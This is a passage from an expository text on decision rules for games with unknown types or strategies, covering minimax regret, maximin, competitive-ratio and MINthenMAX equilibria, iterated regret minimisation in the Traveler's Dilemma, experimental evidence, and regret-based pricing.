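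Not knowing how many players there are helps because a player who picks the cheap server ignores the cost this adds for everyone else there. Players who know the number therefore crowd onto that server, while players who expect a larger crowd spread out. For *k* players who all use the same mixed strategy, the cost is lowest if they act as if 2*k* − 1 were present, so a limit of five is ideal for three players. An organiser who knows the true number should keep it secret to keep the players' costs down, but should announce it if the organiser collects their payments.

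Players who minimise maximum regret also allow for the possibility that they are alone. Suppose they all choose the cheap server with probability *p* above 3/4. A lone player saves 1 by choosing the cheap server, so its expected regret is 1 − *p*. If all five are present, the cheap server costs 12*p* − 9 more than the expensive one, so the expected regret is *p*(12*p* − 9). Other numbers of players give smaller regrets. Maximum regret is lowest when the two expressions are equal, which gives 12*p*² − 8*p* − 1 = 0, so *p* is about 0.774 and the maximum regret is about 0.23.

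Too much caution can also make outcomes worse. Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, consider drivers who think the traffic on a road could be anywhere from 1/*r* to *r* times the reported level. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and a second takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. Drivers who trust the report all take the second road and travel for an hour, although an even split would cut the average to 0.75 hours. With *r* = 2, drivers who minimise their worst-case travel time avoid the second road once its reported traffic exceeds one half, so they split evenly. With a larger *r*, too many avoid it and the average rises again. If they minimised worst-case regret at *r* = 2, four fifths would take the second road and the average would be 0.84 hours.

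### Competitive-ratio equilibrium

A *competitive-ratio equilibrium* measures a player's shortfall as a ratio instead of a difference. Each type minimises the largest value that

(best payoff available against θ₋*i*) ÷ (payoff received against θ₋*i*)

can take over the others' types, given their plans. Computer scientists judge algorithms in the same way when an algorithm must act before it has all its input. If the largest ratio is 2, the player is sure of at least half of what it could have earned with full information.

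Ashlagi and colleagues prove that finite games with positive payoffs have such an equilibrium if players may randomise. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so they can use the existence theorem for minimax regret.

In Apt's game, type L's ratio is 1/(1 − *q*) against U and 2/(2*q*) against B. The value of a match cancels out, so the ratios are equal at *q* = 1/2, and the same is true for type R. Both types therefore toss a fair coin and expect half of their fully informed payoff. The theorem doesn't cover this game because some payoffs are zero, but the coin toss has a positive expected payoff against either type. In the two-cost purchase of parts, the buyer offers 20 with probability 4/11, compared with a probability of 0 under maximin and 4/7 under minimax regret. This mix guarantees the buyer about 64 per cent of its fully informed payoff.

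Ratios make sense only if zero has a definite meaning. Suppose type L also received a fixed fee of 10 in every encounter. Its probability of playing C would rise from 1/2 to about 0.65, although the fee doesn't depend on what either player does. Its safety-level and minimax-regret mixtures would stay the same. The ratio rule is therefore better suited to revenues or running times than to utilities with an arbitrary zero point.

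### Breaking ties: MINthenMAX

Maximin often leaves a player indifferent between actions that seem far from equal. In one of Nehama's examples, two people want to meet at one of four places along a street, in the order LL, L, R, RR. Each would rather meet near their own starting point, which the other doesn't know. Suppose the first person goes to LL from some starting points and to RR from others. If the second person cannot randomise, every choice risks missing the first, so all four have the same worst outcome. Maximin then gives no reason to avoid L, where the two would certainly not meet. Nehama's formula implies that more than 96 per cent of combinations of plans in this game are worst-case equilibria, so the concept is almost useless for predicting what the players will do.

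Under his *MINthenMAX* rule, a player compares actions by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best outcomes. The second person then goes to LL or RR, whichever is nearer.

Nehama objects to breaking ties by comparing second-worst outcomes, which might seem more natural, because the choice could then depend on irrelevant details. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether Bob will go to a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Meeting him is worth 2 to her at Bach and 1 at Stravinsky, and missing him is worth 0. The second-worst outcome is 2 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, so she chooses Bach. If she now distinguishes two kinds of Stravinsky-loving Bob by the football team they support, the second-worst outcome becomes 0 for Bach and stays 1 for Stravinsky, so she switches to Stravinsky.

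Nehama proves that MINthenMAX breaks as many of maximin's ties as possible without violating three conditions. A player must never prefer an action that is worse in some cases and better in none. Its choice must not depend on how the cases are labelled, or on whether it splits a case into two with identical outcomes. An equilibrium under MINthenMAX is also an equilibrium under any other way of breaking maximin's ties that meets these conditions, so it can help an outsider propose a stable agreement without knowing how the parties break ties.

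A MINthenMAX equilibrium doesn't always exist, even if players can randomise. In Nehama's counterexample, one player has a safe action that yields 0 and a risky action that yields 1 or −1, depending on what its counterpart does. In the only worst-case equilibrium, this player mixes the two, which it is willing to do because both have a worst expected payoff of 0. But the risky action has a better best case, so under MINthenMAX the player always takes it. The counterpart's best reply then makes the risky action yield −1, the player returns to the safe action, and the cycle starts again.

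Equilibria do exist in Nehama's model of trade, in which a seller and a buyer each name a price at the same time. They trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and either may stay out. If both valuations were known, the two traders would name the same price. When the valuations are unknown, equilibria can also have two prices, but never more.

In Nehama's example, the item is worth between 10 and 30 to the seller and between 20 and 40 to the buyer. No single price is acceptable to every type. At 25, a buyer who values the item at 22 stays out. With prices of 15 and 35, every type takes part.

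| | Seller's value is 15 or less (names 15) | Seller's value is above 15 (names 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value is below 35 (names 15) | Trade at 15 | No trade |
| Buyer's value is 35 or more (names 35) | Trade at 25 | Trade at 35 |

A buyer who values the item at 30 could guarantee a trade by naming 35, but might then pay 35 and lose 5. The buyer's best worst case is no trade, with a payoff of 0. Among the prices that achieve this, 15 has the best possible outcome, because the buyer gains 15 if the seller also names 15. A player who looks only at the worst and best cases has no reason to name an intermediate price.

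Some worthwhile trades still fail despite wider participation. A buyer who values the item at 34 and a seller who values it at 16 don't trade, although both would gain at a single price of 25. The theory also doesn't determine the prices. Any low price from 10 to 20 can form an equilibrium with any high price from 30 to 40, and there are also single-price equilibria and one in which nobody trades.

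### How much does caution cost?

A maximin strategy is the mixture of actions with the highest worst-case expected payoff over everything the counterparts might do. To find it, a player needs to know only its own payoffs and which actions the others have, not their types or plans. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) compares the payoff this strategy guarantees with the payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

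In one of his games, two agents each send a message over one of two lines. Suppose a message is worth 90 on the fast line and 72 on the slow one, and half as much if both agents use the same line. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each chooses the fast line with probability 2/3 and earns 60 on average. An agent that chooses the fast line with probability 4/9 also earns 60 on average, whatever the other does, while the equilibrium mixture guarantees an average of only 54.

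Tennenholtz considers games with two players and two actions each, in which no action dominates another and there are no ties. He proves that if a player's maximin strategy is a mixture, it guarantees the payoff that the player gets in some Nash equilibrium. If the strategy is a single action, it may guarantee less. In his example, it guarantees 50, while the equilibrium payoff is 52.

How much the cautious agent gives up depends on the equilibrium used for comparison, though. The message game has two other equilibria, in which the agents use different lines and earn 90 and 72. Compared with those, the cautious agent gives up 12 or 30.

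With many agents and two lines, Tennenholtz finds strategies that guarantee about 8/9 of an equilibrium payoff if the slow line is at least half as fast as the other, and 3/4 whatever the speeds. For a first-price auction, the guarantee is only about 37 per cent, and it holds only if bidders know the distribution of valuations. He recommends maximin to people who design agents but does not claim that it predicts behaviour.

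A maximin player may earn more than its guaranteed minimum. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, therefore compare what two maximin players earn against each other with what two players earn in equilibrium. In one of their games, each player divides a budget, say 100, between arms and production, and the two share total production in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, both spend 50 on arms and get 50. A maximin player prepares for a rival that spends everything on arms, and so spends about 41 itself. Two such players each get about 59, because they put more into production. Even against a rival that knows its plan and responds optimally, a maximin player still gets 49.6.

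In other games, caution can lower payoffs. Suppose two firms sell at a price of 300 minus their total output, and each unit costs 180 to make. In equilibrium, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600, provided it has the capacity. If capacity is 60 units, a maximin firm prepares for a rival that makes 60, so it makes 30. Two such firms each earn 1,800, because their lower output raises the price. If capacity is 100, they make 10 units each and earn 1,000. If capacity is 120, a rival at full output would push the price down to cost, so neither firm produces anything.

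Hargreaves Heap and Seven also examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which two players have three actions each and no two outcomes are equally good for a player. They did not allow players to randomise. Of these games, 56,000 have at least one equilibrium. In 54 per cent of those, some equilibrium is better for both players than mutual maximin, and in about 2 per cent, mutual maximin is better for both players than every equilibrium. Where there is more than one equilibrium, players may fail to coordinate on the better one. Where there is only one, the two rules lead to the same actions in 73 per cent of games, equilibrium is better for both players in 23 per cent and maximin is better for both in 4 per cent. These shares give every ranking of outcomes equal weight, so they don't measure how often maximin does better in practice.

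The comparison can also depend on payments that don't affect incentives, such as the bonus for meeting type U. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that adding amounts to a player's payoffs based only on the counterpart's action leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but can determine whether two maximin players do better or worse than in equilibrium.

The table compares the rules, using player 2's behaviour in Apt's game as the example.

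| Rule | What each type looks for | Does a solution always exist in finite games with randomisation? | Probability that type L plays C | Probability that type R plays C | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post equilibrium | A best response whatever the others' types | No | No solution | No solution | Designing rules under which truth-telling is best |
| Minimax-regret equilibrium | The smallest maximum regret over types | Yes | 2/3 | 1/3 | Limiting the loss from not knowing types |
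| Safety-level equilibrium | The highest worst payoff over types | Yes | 1/3 | 2/3 | Securing a minimum payoff against known plans |
| Competitive-ratio equilibrium | The smallest worst ratio of best to actual payoff | Yes, if payoffs are positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | Securing a share of the fully informed payoff |
| MINthenMAX equilibrium | The highest worst payoff, then the highest best payoff | No | 1 without randomisation, 1/3 with it | 0 without randomisation, 2/3 with it | Narrowing down worst-case predictions |
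| Maximin strategy | The highest worst payoff over everything the others might do | Yes | 1/3 | 2/3 | Securing a minimum payoff when plans are unknown |

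## What can be predicted when the counterpart's strategy is unknown too?

A buyer that can't tell what a seller wants usually can't tell how the seller will act either. In the two-cost purchase, the buyer relied on the seller to accept any price that covered its cost, and its mixture of offers did badly when a low-cost seller refused anything below 50. To guard against such sellers, the buyer can compute its regret over everything the seller might do, rather than over the seller's types.

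If the buyer assumes only that no seller accepts less than 20, and doesn't randomise, it offers 55 and its maximum regret is 35. Both figures are the same as when the seller's cost could lie anywhere between 20 and 60, because the buyer loses the same amount from a refusal whether the seller is stubborn or has high costs. The buyer no longer needs a list of types, but it also can't use what it knows about them. If it trusted the seller's acceptance rule and knew that the cost was either 20 or 60, it could limit its regret to 30 by offering 20.

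Two solution concepts use regret over strategies in this way. One keeps equilibrium but allows players to doubt it, and the other doesn't use equilibrium.

### An equilibrium that players doubt

Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, study games in which everyone knows the payoffs but not how the others will play. A player may doubt that its counterpart is rational, meaning that the counterpart plays a best response to some belief. It may also be unsure of the counterpart's *conjecture*, or belief about what the others will do, and an unusual conjecture can make a rational counterpart as surprising as an irrational one.

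Regret works as before, except that a player computes it against each combination of the others' actions instead of their types. For a mixed strategy σᵢ and a belief π about those actions, *R*ᵢ(σᵢ, π) is the average of these regrets. Each player also has a set Πᵢ of beliefs that it considers possible. A *Renou–Schlag equilibrium* is a set of strategies σ* that meets two conditions for every player:

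- Πᵢ contains the others' equilibrium strategies σ*₋*i*, and
- σ*ᵢ minimises the largest value of *R*ᵢ(σᵢ, π) over all π in Πᵢ.

If Πᵢ contains only the equilibrium strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If it contains every belief, each player minimises its maximum regret over everything the others could do. Most of Renou and Schlag's results concern cases in between, where a player believes the others follow the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and knows nothing about what they do otherwise. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind if players may randomise.

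One of their games resembles a dispute in which each side can yield or insist. The payoffs are the same for both players.

| Action | Payoff if the other yields | Payoff if the other insists | Regret if the other yields | Regret if the other insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Insist | 5 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

If the players have no doubt about each other, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player yields and the other insists, and in the third each yields with probability 3/5. Enough doubt, measured by ε, removes the first two. A player that expects its counterpart to yield loses 2 by yielding too, but gains 3 by yielding if the counterpart unexpectedly insists. It keeps insisting only while 2(1 − ε) is at least 3ε, so the first two equilibria last until ε exceeds 40 per cent. The mixed equilibrium survives any amount of doubt. Even a player that knows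 nothing about its counterpart yields with probability 3/5, because its expected regret is then 1.2 whatever the counterpart does.

Renou and Schlag prove that in every such equilibrium a player acts as if it had picked the belief in Πᵢ that exposes it to the most regret and then played a best response to that belief. The belief is again a least favourable prior, but over the counterpart's actions instead of its types.

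With several counterparts, a player's choice can also depend on whether it doubts each one separately or has a single doubt about the group. Renou and Schlag analyse a three-player game in which one action fails only if both counterparts misbehave, and the other fails if exactly one does. With ε at 10 per cent and separate doubts, both counterparts misbehave at most 1 per cent of the time, so the player chooses the first action. With a single doubt about the pair, both could misbehave 10 per cent of the time, and the player tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions. A single doubt is more suitable for counterparts that could misbehave together, for example because they run the same software.

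Hyafil and Boutilier's players are unsure of each other's types but certain of each other's plans, while players in Renou and Schlag's main model are certain of the types but unsure of the plans. The two definitions of regret also differ when a counterpart randomises. Suppose a player wins 1 for correctly guessing a counterpart's fair coin toss. Every guess earns 1/2 on average, so the player has no regret under Hyafil and Boutilier's definition. Renou and Schlag compare each guess with the actual toss, so they count an average regret of 1/2.

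When Renou and Schlag extend their model to private information, they again assume that plans are known, and they call Hyafil and Boutilier's concept a slight variant of the resulting concept. They add that a larger type set could bring back doubts about rationality. In the purchase example, the buyer could add a further type: a seller with a cost of 20 that holds out for 50.

### Deleting strategies round by round

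Halpern and Pass drop the requirement that a player's beliefs include an equilibrium. In *iterated regret minimisation*, a player starts with all the strategies available to each side and computes the maximum regret of each of its own. It keeps only those with the lowest maximum regret and assumes that the other players do the same. It then recomputes regret using only the remaining strategies, and repeats the process until no more strategies are eliminated. Halpern and Pass prove that at least one strategy for each player always remains.

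Their main example is the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline damages two travellers' identical luggage and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both that amount. Otherwise, the traveller who claimed less gets the lower claim plus a $2 bonus, and the other gets the lower claim minus a $2 penalty.

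The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If both claimed 100, either could get 101 by claiming 99. The other would then prefer 98, and the same reasoning continues down to the minimum.

Suppose a traveller has no idea what the other will claim. Claiming 2 can lead to a regret of 97, because it earns 4 against a claim of 100, when claiming 99 would have earned 101. If the other claims 99, claiming 100 earns 97, when claiming 98 would have earned 100. This regret of 3 is the largest that claiming 100 can produce. The claims from 96 to 99 have the same maximum regret, and all lower claims have more, so each traveller considers only claims from 96 to 100 in the second round.

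| Claim | Maximum regret in the first round | Maximum regret in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4 | deleted |
| 96 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 3 | 2 |
| 98 | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |

A claim of 97 does better than the rest because it is low enough to do fairly well against 100 and loses little to the one remaining claim below it. Only 97 survives, so both travellers receive 97 instead of 2.

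The prediction depends on the size of the bonus and penalty, *p*. For *p* up to 49, claims of 100 − 2*p* or more survive the first round, and only 101 − 2*p* survives the second. The travellers therefore claim 81 when *p* = 10, but they claim 2 when *p* is 50 or more. The Nash equilibrium is 2 for every *p* above 1. Randomising makes little difference at *p* = 2, since Halpern and Pass show that no mixed strategy brings the maximum regret below 2.9.

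In the dispute over yielding, the maximum regret is 2 for yielding and 3 for insisting. If players cannot randomise, both therefore yield and earn 3 each. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because each would rather insist if it knew the other was yielding, and it is not a Renou–Schlag equilibrium at any level of doubt ε.

In games of this type, usually known as Hawk-Dove or Chicken, both players yield only if a player gains less by insisting against one who yields than they lose by insisting against one who also insists. Halpern and Pass state that both players yield in every such game, but this condition follows from their own definition. If the prize for insisting rises from 5 to 7, yielding has a maximum regret of 4, and both players then insist and lose 3 each.

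Their method can also single out one outcome in games where players only need to coordinate. In the data-format example, suppose matching on format A is worth 3 to each agent and matching on B is worth 1. Choosing A risks a regret of 1 and choosing B risks a regret of 3, so both choose A, although matching on B is also a Nash equilibrium. But if the agents may randomise, each lowers its maximum regret by choosing B a quarter of the time, and they fail to match in 3 out of 8 encounters.

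### Starting from a shorter list

Allowing for every strategy a counterpart could use can lead to odd results. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose between cooperating and defecting in every round. Suppose each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. Halpern and Pass show that players who use iterated regret minimisation and allow for every possible strategy defect in every round. They do so because each must allow for a counterpart that opens by defecting and afterwards cooperates only with players who also defected. Over ten rounds, the number of possible strategies has 308 digits.

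Halpern and Pass therefore let players begin with a shorter list, which they call prior beliefs, although it contains no probabilities. In their example, each player thinks the other will play tit for tat for *k* rounds and then defect until the end. Tit for tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Each player knows *k* lies between 0 and the number of rounds, but not how likely each value is.

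With the payoffs above and ten rounds of play, always defecting has a maximum regret of 18, because a player who does so earns 13 but could have earned 31 against a counterpart that was ready to cooperate throughout. Strategies with *k* equal to 8, 9 or 10 have a maximum regret of only 2, so they remain after the first round of elimination. In the second, *k* = 9 has a maximum regret of 1 and the other two have 2, so both players cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last.

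If a player's list contains just one strategy for each counterpart, minimising regret is the same as playing a best response. So if the players list only each other's strategies from a Nash equilibrium, they will play that equilibrium. The length of the list determines how far the prediction departs from standard theory, but Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they have no good account of where the list comes from.

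### Objections and replies

In the Traveler's Dilemma, iterated regret minimisation deletes every Nash equilibrium and predicts that both travellers will claim 97. A game theorist may object that a solution concept shouldn't do this, because a traveller who expects the other to claim 97 should claim 96, and so has a reason to depart from the prediction. Halpern and Pass reply that a player can't best respond to a strategy it doesn't know, and they recommend the concept for intelligent but inexperienced players who meet a game for the first time. Their reply doesn't support the prediction once players have seen each other's claims.

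The procedure can also delete a strategy that becomes a player's best choice once other strategies are deleted. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, player 1 has an action *b* that always earns it 1 more than its other action, *a*. Player 2 can play *x*, which earns it 100 against *a* and 0 against *b*, or *y*, which earns it 0 against *a* and 1 against *b*. Player 2's regret could reach 100 with *y* but only 1 with *x*, so it deletes *y* in the first round. Player 1 deletes *a* in the same round, so player 2 is left playing *x* against *b* and earns 0, because it guarded against an action that a rational player 1 would never take. In a Renou–Schlag equilibrium, by contrast, player 2 plays *y* as long as its doubt about player 1 is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

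Halpern and Pass think another case arguably illustrates a problem. Two players each choose a level from 1 to 20, and if they choose the same level *k*, each earns 2 to the power *k*. A player one level above its counterpart loses slightly more than it would have earned by matching the counterpart's level. In every other case, a player earns nothing. The maximum regret is 1,048,578 at level 20 and 1,048,576 at every other level, so both players delete level 20. They then delete level 19 for the same reason, and so on down to level 1, where each earns 2 instead of the 1,048,576 each would have earned if both had chosen level 20.

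A further objection is that in the second round a player assumes its counterpart also minimises regret, which it had no grounds to assume in the first round. If it were certain of this, it would play a best response, which in the Traveler's Dilemma isn't 97. The procedure therefore needs an *epistemic* justification, an account of what players believe that makes its steps reasonable.

Halpern and Pass answer by ranking a player's beliefs. The main belief is that the others might do anything. The second, which has vanishingly small weight relative to the first, is that they minimise regret given that same ignorance. The third assumes one more step of such reasoning, and so on. The player first minimises regret under its main belief and uses each later belief only to break ties. Halpern and Pass prove that such a player would choose exactly the strategies that survive their procedure. On this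 reading, the limit on regret from the first round holds even if the player is wrong about the counterpart's reasoning. For example, a claim of 97 has a maximum regret of 3 against any claim from 2 to 100.

This tie-breaking depends on comparing each claim in the second round only with claims that the traveller hasn't deleted, as Halpern and Pass do. If the other traveller claims 96, the best reply is 95, which earns 97, while claiming 97 earns 94. If the traveller still counts 95 as something it could have done, the maximum regret from claiming 97 is 3 again and all five claims remain. Bobbio (2017), in *A plausibility model for Iterated Eliminating Regret-Dominated Strategies algorithm*, raises this point against a formal model of the procedure by Cui, Luo and Sim. Cui, Luo and Sim believed that their model led to 97, but Bobbio shows that their definitions leave all the claims from 96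 to 100.

The outcome also depends on how many claims a player deletes at a time, which Halpern and Pass leave as an open problem. Suppose both travellers delete only the claim of 100 in the second round. Of the remaining claims, 96 and 97 have the lowest maximum regret, which is 2. Once the travellers delete 98 and 99, 96 has no regret and 97 has a regret of 2, so they claim 96. These choices change the exact figure of 97 but not the prediction that travellers make high claims.

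### What people do

Halpern and Pass developed their concept partly to account for experiments in which people don't play Nash equilibria. In one, published by Becker, Carter and Naeve in 2005, 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies for the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 2. Of the 45 who chose a single claim, 33 claimed at least 95 and only 3 claimed 2. Against all the submitted strategies, a claim of 97 earned the most, an average of $85.09, while a claim of 2 earned $3.92.

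These results fit the first round of regret minimisation better than the second, because the claims were spread out and 10 of the 45 players claimed 100. Another explanation is that some people claim 100 out of generosity and others undercut them slightly. Halpern and Pass reply that this doesn't explain why behaviour changes with the size of the bonus. In experiments in 1999, Capra and colleagues found that people made high claims when the bonus was small and kept making them when the game was repeated. With a large bonus, they started much lower and moved to the minimum within a few rounds. Regret minimisation predicts the difference between small and large bonuses, but it doesn't account for learning over repeated play.

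A matching game that Goeree and Holt tested in 2001 gives a more precise comparison. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 320 if both choose heads, 80 if both choose tails and 40 if their choices differ. Player 2 earns 80 if their choices differ and 40 if they match.

| | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 87.5% |
| Iterated regret minimisation, without randomising | 100% | 100% |
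| Iterated regret minimisation, with randomising | 87.5% | 50% |
| People in the experiment | 96% | 86% |

If players cannot randomise, player 1 chooses heads to avoid missing the 320, and player 2 anticipates this in the second round and chooses tails. Most people in the experiment made these choices. If players may randomise, the procedure mispredicts player 2, because only an even mixture minimises player 2's regret in the first round, which leaves no other strategy to choose in the second. The Nash equilibrium mispredicts player 1. The procedure therefore fits this experiment only when mixtures are excluded, whereas the existence theorem for Hyafil and Boutilier's equilibrium requires mixtures.

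Calford's (2016) doctoral thesis contains evidence on both sides. In a study by Calford and Ryan Oprea, two people each decided when to enter a market. Both gained by waiting for a while, but each wanted to enter before the other. The researchers changed the speed of the game's clock, so that people's reaction delays took up more or less of the game. Their original theory was consistent with the results but allowed a wide range of outcomes. Minimax regret described the data best and captured how behaviour changed with the length of the delays. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

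Another experiment in the thesis suggests the opposite, although Calford designed it to study attitudes to uncertainty, not regret. These were the payoffs in Canadian dollars, with the row player's first:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 20 | 14, 12 |
| B | 14, 20 | 25, 12 |
| C | 18, 12 | 18, 22 |

The column player's worst regret is the difference between 22 and 12 if it chooses X, and the difference between 20 and 12 if it chooses Y. A column player who minimises maximum regret without randomising therefore chooses Y, whatever its attitude to risk. In the experiment, about three quarters of the column players who passed a comprehension test chose X, as they would in the game's Nash equilibrium.

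Calford then showed a new group how their opponents had behaved in two earlier games that measured attitudes to risk and ambiguity. All 26 column players whose opponents had chosen the options with the highest expected payoff picked X. Only 30 per cent of the 23 whose opponents had been cautious in both games did so, since a cautious opponent is likely to play C. People who had only guessed their opponents' attitudes did not visibly act on those guesses. In these experiments, evidence about a counterpart's preferences changed behaviour considerably. This favours models that let players use such evidence over models that treat every action as equally open.

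Some evidence also supports the doubts in Renou and Schlag's model. Renou and Schlag cite experiments in which most people seemed unsure whether others would avoid actions that are always worse than an alternative. Calford describes a 2015 experiment by Kneeland in which 94 per cent of people acted rationally, but only 72 per cent believed their opponents were rational.

### Which concept suits which game

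The table applies the concepts to the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 2 and to the dispute over yielding. Each player in these games has only one possible type, so Hyafil and Boutilier's concept gives the Nash equilibria.

| Concept | What a player assumes about the others' strategies | Traveler's Dilemma | Yield or insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret equilibrium | It knows the plan of every type | Both claim 2 | One yields and one insists, or each yields with probability 3/5 |
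| Renou–Schlag equilibrium with doubt ε | They follow the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε | Claiming 2 is an equilibrium only if ε is at most about 2% | The same, but the lopsided outcomes require ε of at most 40% |
| Iterated regret minimisation without randomising | They might do anything; ties are broken by assuming that they minimise regret too | Both claim 97 | Both yield |

Hyafil and Boutilier's concept suits agents whose decision rules are public or easy to work out, but whose costs or valuations are private. Renou and Schlag's is better for settings where counterparts usually follow established conduct, such as a market with a customary way of setting prices. It requires a value for ε, which is a probability, but an analyst can vary ε and see when the prediction changes. In the Traveler's Dilemma, suppose a traveller expects the other to claim 2. Claiming 99 instead of 2 loses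 2 if the other does so, but gains 97 if the other unexpectedly claims 100. Claiming 2 therefore stops being an equilibrium once ε exceeds 2/99.

Iterated regret minimisation is most plausible for a single encounter between strangers, where neither has a record of the other's behaviour and a wrong guess about it would be harmful. Like the other two concepts, it predicts that players with a dominant action will take it, which means defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

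None of the three removes both the prior over types and the knowledge of plans. Halpern and Pass extend their procedure to games with private information, but they average regret over types using a known distribution, which restores the probabilities that Hyafil and Boutilier dropped. An agent with neither a prior nor knowledge of the counterpart's plans can still minimise regret over the counterpart's actions, as the buyer did when it offered 55, if its own payoff doesn't depend on the counterpart's type. If its payoff does depend on the type, as with the sealed box of unknown quality, the agent has to consider every combination of type and action it thinks possible.

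## What do regret-minimising sellers, bidders, negotiators and mediators do?

When a seller names one price and the buyer can only accept or refuse, the buyer does best to accept any price below its value. The seller therefore knows how a buyer with any given value will act, and is uncertain only about what that value is. This makes pricing the simplest setting for studying what minimising regret recommends. The problem is harder when there are competitors or when both sides have private information.

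### Selling to a buyer of unknown value

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, consider a seller who knows only the range of values a buyer might have. Suppose the item costs the seller nothing, the buyer values it between 0 and 1, and the seller charges a fixed price *p*. If the buyer's value is 1, the seller could have charged 1 and so loses 1 − *p*. If the value is just below *p*, the seller makes no sale and loses almost *p*. A price of 1/2 minimises the larger of these losses, giving a maximum regret of 1/2.

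The seller can do better by drawing its price at random. Bergemann and Schlag's seller draws from a range of prices that starts above zero. It excludes low-value buyers because missing a sale to them causes little regret.

For values between 0 and 1, a short calculation gives the rule. Let the price have density 1/*p* between 1/e and 1, where e is about 2.718, so the lowest price is about 0.368. A buyer with a value *v* in this range accepts every price up to *v*, so the seller expects to earn

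∫ from 1/e to *v* of *p* · (1/*p*) d*p* = *v* − 1/e.

A seller who knew the value would earn *v*. The regret is therefore 1/e, or about 0.368, for every buyer in this range. Buyers with lower values never buy, and the regret is then *v*, which is less than 1/e. No other lottery over prices has a smaller maximum regret, because under one distribution of values every price leaves an expected regret of at least 1/e.

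| Buyer's value | Earnings at a fixed price of 1/2 | Regret at a fixed price of 1/2 | Expected earnings with a random price | Expected regret with a random price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.122 | 0.368 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.368 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.632 | 0.368 |

Maximin cannot rank a seller's prices if the buyer's value may be zero, because any price could then earn nothing. If the lowest possible value is above zero, a maximin seller charges exactly that value. Caldentey, Liu and Lobel (2016), in *Intertemporal Pricing Under Minimax Regret*, reject maximin for pricing on these grounds and call its solution exceedingly conservative.

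A Bayesian seller who believes that all values are equally likely charges 1/2. If that belief is right, the Bayesian earns 0.25 per buyer on average. The randomising seller earns about 0.20, roughly a fifth less, but has some protection if the belief is wrong. If every buyer in fact values the item at 0.49, the Bayesian earns nothing and the randomising seller earns 0.122.

Many sellers have some idea of demand but don't fully trust it. Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, study a seller who knows that the true distribution of values is close to an estimated one. Both maximin and minimax regret then lead to a lower price than the seller would charge if it trusted the estimate. In the example with no information, by contrast, the regret-minimising seller's random price averages 0.63, higher than the 0.50 a Bayesian seller with a uniform prior would charge.

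The seller could also compare its earnings with the ideal as a ratio. *Monopoly Pricing with Unknown Demand* (Weber, 2025) uses this ratio to set prices. The buyer's lowest possible value then matters much more. If values lie between 0.1 and 1, the best random price guarantees about 30 per cent of the buyer's value. If they lie between 0.01 and 1, it guarantees about 18 per cent, and if they can be zero, it guarantees nothing. The regret-minimising price is the same in all three cases.

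### Spreading prices over time

A seller that randomises its price loses its guarantee if a buyer can walk away and ask again without penalty, because the buyer can wait for a draw close to 0.368. Caldentey and colleagues rule out randomising and let the seller change its price over a selling season. The seller knows neither what customers will pay nor when they will arrive, and a payment is worth less the later it comes.

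Suppose again that values lie between 0 and 1, and that customers buy as soon as the price falls to their value. A high price early in the season delays payments from low-value customers, but a low price gives high-value customers too good a deal. One optimal path starts at 0.75, reaches 0.50 when a payment is worth half as much as at the start, and ends at 0.25 when it is worth a third. The maximum regret is then 1/4, compared with 1/e for a single random price. No optimal path goes below this one. Others can be higher early in the season and for a while after the price reaches 0.50, but all of them charge exactly 0.50 when a payment is worth half as much as at the start.

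The gain depends on the season being long. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, this one would last 11 years. If the season is so short that a payment at the end is still worth 90 per cent of one at the start, maximum regret is about 0.47, and a single random price would be better.

Customers who foresee the price cuts and time their purchases also raise the seller's regret. The best price path against them is flatter, with a lower starting price and a higher final one. Caldentey and colleagues show that a seller who doesn't know whether its customers plan ahead should price as if they all do. Their results assume the seller commits to its prices in advance, since it might otherwise want to change them partway through.

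### Competing on price

Renou and Schlag apply their equilibrium to two firms with no costs that sell the same product to a customer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper firm. In the Nash equilibrium both charge zero, because each would undercut any higher price. A firm that charges zero has no regret if its rival does the same, but it misses a profit of almost 1 if the rival unexpectedly charges 1.

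Now suppose that each firm believes the other follows the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and might do anything otherwise. Each firm then draws its price from the range between ε and 1, and the probability that it charges *p* or less is

*G*(*p*) = (1 − ε/*p*) / (1 − ε).

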